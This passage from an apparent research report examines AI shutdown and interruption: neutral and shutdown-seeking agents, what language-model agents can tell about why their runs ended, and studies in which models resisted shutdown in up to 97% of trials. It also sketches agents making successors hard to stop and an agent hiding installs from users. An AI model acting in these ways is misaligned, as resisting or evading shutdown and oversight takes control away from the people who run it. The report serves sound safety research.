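The design also depends on the agent stopping at the recorded time. If the log closes at step 60 but the robot can keep delivering parcels, a run with extra deliveries counts as a better run of the same length, so the robot has a reason to keep working after the supposed stop. Soares and colleagues point out that the right moment to stop can be unclear. An agent halfway through a construction project might endanger people nearby if it halted its machinery at once, but dismantling everything safely could keep parts of it active for days.

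Even an agent that stops completely may care about what happens afterwards. Suppose the robot wants parcels delivered by anyone at any time. It would prefer a 60-step run in which it builds a second robot that keeps delivering after it stops over a 60-step run in which it doesn't. Its neutrality covers only its own run, so it could also gain by making the second robot hard to stop. This resembles the machinery problem with compensation. Thornley acknowledges the concern but notes that an agent can easily copy itself, and exact copies would be neutral too. Building a capable agent without that neutrality would probably require new training, which people could watch for.

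### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an agent the final goal of being shut down. The designers keep the off-button out of the agent's reach and press it once the agent has done useful work. If the agent escapes their control and reaches the button, it should press the button and do nothing else. Goldstein and Robinson describe this as a tripwire that would reveal dangerous capabilities before the agent could use them to harm people.

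How the agent brings about its shutdown matters most here. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 10 when an operator switches it off, which the operator does after each delivery. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for a delivery that takes 70 steps is worth about 4.9 at the start. Driving at the operator might get the robot switched off in five steps, which would make the reward worth about 9.5.

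Soares and colleagues raised this danger for any agent that values shutdown too highly. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is less serious than it seems. In the robot's case, though, the reward must depend on whether the operator pressed the button because the parcel had arrived or because the robot was about to hit someone, so recording only that a person pressed it isn't enough.

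## What language-model agents can tell about how their runs end

A robot that loses power usually gets no second look at the run it was on. A language-model agent often can, because its whole run is a text that somebody can save and send back. The model writes text and requests tools, such as a command line or a web search. A surrounding program runs the tools, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only its context window to work from. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes this as a "working memory", containing all the text the model can refer to as it writes. (Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models.)

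This means a stop ends the episode only if nobody later sends the text back to the model. If somebody does, even a week later, the stop was an interruption, and the model can look back on it. How much it can find out about the stop depends on what the program wrote into the text when the run stopped.

### Labels for the program

Anthropic's *Agent loop* documents a toolkit for building agents on Claude and gives the example of an agent that fixes a bug in four turns. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then writes a short report. The run ends there because the report contains no tool requests. If the developer had capped the run at two turns, it would have stopped before the edit, with no final reply.

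In either case, the toolkit sends the developer's program a result with a label, such as success, turn limit, spending limit or execution error. If the developer later resumes the session, the toolkit restores the files the model read, its analysis and its actions. The developer can also give the model the label by adding it to the next message.

Single responses also carry labels for why they ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a natural end, a token limit, a full context window and several others. The label accompanies the response but isn't part of its text. In the sample code for continuing after a token limit, the program sends back the unfinished answer and asks the model to continue. This request shows the model that its answer is incomplete but doesn't include the reason.

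Another sample ends a cut-off answer with a note to the reader that the answer hit the token limit. A developer who keeps this note in the conversation history also gives the model a cause label, perhaps unintentionally.

The table shows what a model typically has to go on:

| Ending | What the model sees before it | What it sees if the run resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model declares itself done | Its own final reply as it writes it | That reply and a new request |
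| Token or turn limit | A countdown, if the developer or the service supplies one | Unfinished work, often without the reason |
| Tool or server failure | An error message if a tool failed, usually nothing if the server did | Whatever the program saved |
| The user interrupts | Nothing | Unfinished work, plus a marker in some coding agents |
| An operator stops the run | Nothing, unless somebody announces it | Whatever the operator sends back |

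A failed tool doesn't have to end the run. The model may read the error message and try something else.

### Countdowns

Pardo and colleagues gave their time-aware agents the number of steps left as an input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive similar information. Each request begins with the size of the context window, 200,000 tokens, and after every tool call the model gets an update, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. Anthropic trained these models to use the figures to keep working until the very end, according to its *Understanding the context window* from October 2025.

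Anthropic has not extended these notices to its newer models. For many of those, a developer can set a task budget instead, which gives the model a running countdown of the tokens left for the task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* follows an agent with 100,000 tokens as it checks some code for security problems:

- It writes 5,000 tokens, including a tool request, which leaves 95,000.
- It reads a tool result of 2,800 tokens and writes another 4,000, which leaves 88,200.
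- It reads a result of 1,200 tokens and writes a report of 6,000, which leaves 81,000.

This countdown is advisory, and the model may run over it to finish an action. The enforced limit is a separate cap on each response. A cap of 5,500 tokens would have allowed the first two responses but cut off the report while the countdown still showed more than 80,000 tokens left. A countdown therefore helps the model anticipate one kind of ending, and only if the developer coordinates the budget and the cap. It doesn't indicate whether a user is about to interrupt.

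The countdown can also be wrong. Some developers use their own code to replace old parts of a long conversation with a summary. The server has no record of the tokens used by the deleted parts, so the countdown restarts from the full total unless the developer supplies the number of tokens left.

Task budgets aren't available in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a current Claude model working there gets neither kind of countdown. It could still estimate how much it has written, but elapsed time makes an agent time-aware only if it also has the limit.

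Many agents avoid running out of room by compacting the conversation, which means replacing its older parts with a summary. *Claude session file schema*, a set of notes on how Claude Code stores its sessions, reproduces a record from December 2025 in which the model receives a summary introduced with the explanation that the previous conversation "ran out of context". By contrast, for models before Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's systems used to cut an overlong context without notifying the model that part of the conversation was missing.

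### When the user interrupts

Anthropic explains that a Claude Code user can press Esc to interrupt the model in the middle of a response. The model produces no more text after that, so it can detect the interruption only from the transcript, once the user sends another message.

For a time, when a user interrupted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the program notified the user's interface but recorded nothing in the history that the model would read. Graika, jif-oai and Traut describe the result in *fix*, a change to the agent's code. On the next message, the model had a transcript of work in progress and no sign that anyone had stopped it. It could then resume the work or repeat actions it had already taken, such as reopening a request to merge code into a project.

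An agent can evidently undo an override even when it has no incentive to resist it. The program recorded why the run had stopped, but the model never received that record, so it continued.

The change adds a hidden message to the history after each interruption. The message identifies the turn, gives interruption as the reason it ended, and includes the sentence "The user interrupted the previous turn." It also contains an instruction not to continue or repeat that work unless the user explicitly asks, and a warning that some commands may have been partly carried out, so the model should check the current state before trying again. Graika and colleagues made sure the message stays in the history when the program compacts a long conversation.

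One of their tests interrupts a command that would have run for 60 seconds and checks that the next request contains the message. A script writes the replies instead of a model, so the test shows that the label arrives but not whether a model would follow the advice.

Claude Code's transcripts contain similar entries, with a different wording if the user interrupted a tool call.

These markers show who stopped the run but not why. The marker is the same whether the user saw a dangerous command or remembered a missing detail. The user's next message often makes the reason clear, as when a user in *SWE-chat* repeated a request to edit a README file. If the user says nothing about the interruption, the model has to guess which part of its work was the problem.

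The absence of a marker is also weak evidence of how a run ended. In the Codex change, the program writes a marker only if it recorded the reason for stopping as an interruption. In Claude Code, a user can roll the conversation back to a point before an interruption, and the model then presumably has no trace of it.

A milder override is easier to detect. Developers can require a person's approval before the agent uses certain tools. If the person refuses, the agent receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it can't proceed. The agent therefore learns of the override while it is still running. It may not learn whether a person was responsible, since an automatic check can also block a tool and return a rejection message.

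### Operators, classifiers and crashes

When an operator shuts down the whole process, the model usually gets no warning. The toolkit for Claude agents has a message for when the host computer is exiting, but sends it to the developer's program rather than to the model. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, gives the program separate labels for a run that somebody cancelled, one that paused for human input, one that reached its token limit and one that ended naturally.

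Even a label as specific as "cancelled" leaves some doubt about the cause. It means that a person or program called the framework's cancel function, for example an operator or a script that cancels every run after an hour. This report defines the first as an override and the second as a timeout. To tell them apart, a developer has to record who or what made the call.

Safety classifiers create another ambiguity. These are separate programs that check a conversation for prohibited content and can stop a response. Such a stop is an override if the classifier acts for the people who run the service. The API through which programs call Claude labels the stop a refusal. Anthropic's documentation explains this label as Claude declining to respond, but also attributes it to safety classifiers. Strands Agents describes its own refusal label as meaning that a classifier intervened.

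Anyone who trained a model on these logs could therefore mistake another system's decision for the model's own. The response does include the policy category that triggered the stop, which helps explain the decision.

After a crash, the program may have little information either. The Claude toolkit reports an execution error with no stop reason, and the cost figures may be zero. If someone resumes the run from the saved files, the transcript may look the same as it would if an operator had stopped the run.

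### What the model can infer from a broken transcript

Where a transcript breaks off is a clue to why the run ended. The Claude toolkit checks spending after each response arrives, so its spending cap doesn't cut a response in half. Its turn cap stops the run between turns. A token limit can cut an answer off mid-sentence, and a user or a crash can stop the run almost anywhere.

Suppose a resumed transcript ends in the middle of a sentence, and that token limits cause 60% of such breaks and users the other 40%. Suppose also that the next message simply asks the model to continue after 95% of the token limits but only 10% of the user interruptions. If the model sees that request, the probability of a token limit rises from 60% to

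$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93$$

The reasoning is the same as for the operator who reaches for the console before pressing stop. The model needs some idea of how common each cause is, and it can't get that from a single transcript. It would have to learn it from training or from records of other runs.

The inference also becomes less reliable if developers automate their replies. If a program prompts the model to continue after every kind of break, the reply doesn't help the model tell the breaks apart.

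### How a past ending can reach a later run

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts without the conversation history from earlier ones, so an interruption on Monday leaves nothing in the context of a new session on Tuesday. Information about it can reach Tuesday's run only through a resumed transcript, saved notes or training.

A resumed transcript has the most detail, but parts may be missing. Many of Anthropic's earlier models lose their previous reasoning when a new request begins, so a resumed model may see the command it ran before the interruption but not why it ran it. Anthropic's more recent models keep that reasoning by default. Compaction can also remove instructions the user gave early in the conversation, so Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the program adds to every request.

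Claude Code can save notes for later sessions, and users can write their own instructions. The model can't record a stop before it happens, so it can note one only if somebody resumes the session. It can do this when a user interrupts, explains the mistake and lets it continue, but not when a user closes the window in annoyance. Unless something else supplies the missing stops, the notes will over-represent those that people followed up. If serious objections more often lead people to abandon the session, the notes will also make users look easier to satisfy than they are.

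The program could write the note itself, since it often has a label for the ending and keeps running after the model has stopped. In a later session, the model could then read that a user stopped the last three runs during software installation. It might expect another stop and ask before installing anything, or it might install the software in a way the user is less likely to notice. The earlier experiments on learning from overrides raise the same problem, but here the agent could change its behaviour without further training.

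Training changes the model rather than its context. A developer may train on transcripts that contain interruption markers, or on answers that a length limit cut off. The model may then behave as though it anticipates such endings without being able to recall any of them. It can also learn that people interrupt software agents, and why, by training on ordinary text. This general knowledge helps it interpret a marker, but the model can't use it to tell whether somebody interrupted a particular run.

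### Recognizing a test is a different skill

Researchers call a model's ability to identify facts about itself and its circumstances "situational awareness". *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task with 1,400 questions adapted from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark. Some questions present text typical of pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment, and others present a log from one of these stages. The model has to identify which stage it is most likely in.

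Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' average score for situational awareness was 0.71 out of 1, but that score gives equal weight to the stage questions and a second task. Their average on the stage questions alone could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1, depending on how they did on the second task. Guessing among four stages would score about 0.25, so even the lowest possible average is better than chance.

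A high score would not show that a model can explain why its run ended, because a model could identify every stage correctly and still have no way to tell a user's interruption from a server crash. Clues to the current stage can appear anywhere in the text. For example, a customer's request suggests deployment, and an artificial multiple-choice question suggests a test. But the cause of an ending may leave no clue, because it takes effect after the model's last word.

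Knowing whether it is being tested or deployed can help a model guess why a run was cut off. Suppose token limits cause 95% of cut-off runs in tests and 60% in deployment. A model that correctly identifies a test should raise its estimate that a token limit ended the run, but it still can't tell whether this run is among the other 5%. Likewise, tests of whether models recognize when they are being evaluated don't show whether they can tell why a given run ended.

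A more direct evaluation could start from runs whose causes are in the developer's log. The evaluator would resume each run and ask the model why it had stopped, in three versions:

- With the marker left in the transcript, the question mostly tests reading.
- With the marker removed but the user's next message left in, it tests inference from ordinary clues.
- With both removed, the model should answer that it can't tell, or give probabilities that match how common the causes are. A confident answer would count against it, even if it happened to be right.

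The question itself reveals that the run stopped, whereas the model in the Codex case had no sign that there was anything to explain. The evaluator should therefore also resume some runs with an unrelated request and check whether the model goes back to the work the user stopped.

### A person's decision or an obstacle

Shutdown experiments differ from most of these cases because the model learns of the ending while it can still act. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials in which 13 models were given simple tasks in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Compliance differed greatly between models and depended on how strongly and clearly the instruction to allow shutdown was worded. Some models failed to comply in up to 97% of trials, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

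In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind responded to the early results by arguing that ambiguous instructions explain much of this behaviour. A model told to finish a task and allow a shutdown can't always do both, and the instructions may not make clear which comes first. The effect of wording in the later trials supports this explanation. The 97% figure is harder to account for, although an instruction can explicitly forbid interference and still leave unclear whether it takes priority over the task.

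The results don't show whether the models treated the shutdown as a person's decision or as an obstacle in the task. A good coding agent doesn't give up when a command fails or a server stops responding, and developers have reason to reward this persistence in training. If a model treats a shutdown as a technical fault, it may try to work around it in the same way. In the off-switch game, the robot likewise has a reason to let a person decide whether to switch it off, but not to allow a shutdown caused by lightning.

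One finding weakly supports the second reading. The models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer usually sets the rules for a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. If their behaviour had depended on whose decision the shutdown was, they should presumably have obeyed the developer's instruction at least as often as the user's. But they may have been more likely to follow any instruction that came with the task, whoever wrote it.

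A follow-up experiment could separate the two readings by changing only the announced cause of the shutdown, which would be an operator, scheduled maintenance or a power fault. The task and the instruction to allow shutdown would stay the same. The models would be using the cause if they complied more often when it was the operator, but not if they complied equally in all three cases. The instruction has to be equally clear in each version, because models can read an announcement that an operator has decided to stop the run as an order in itself.

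If a model complied more often when an announcement named an operator, it would also come to depend on that label. A model that complied only with announcements naming a person might ignore a real override that did not name anyone.
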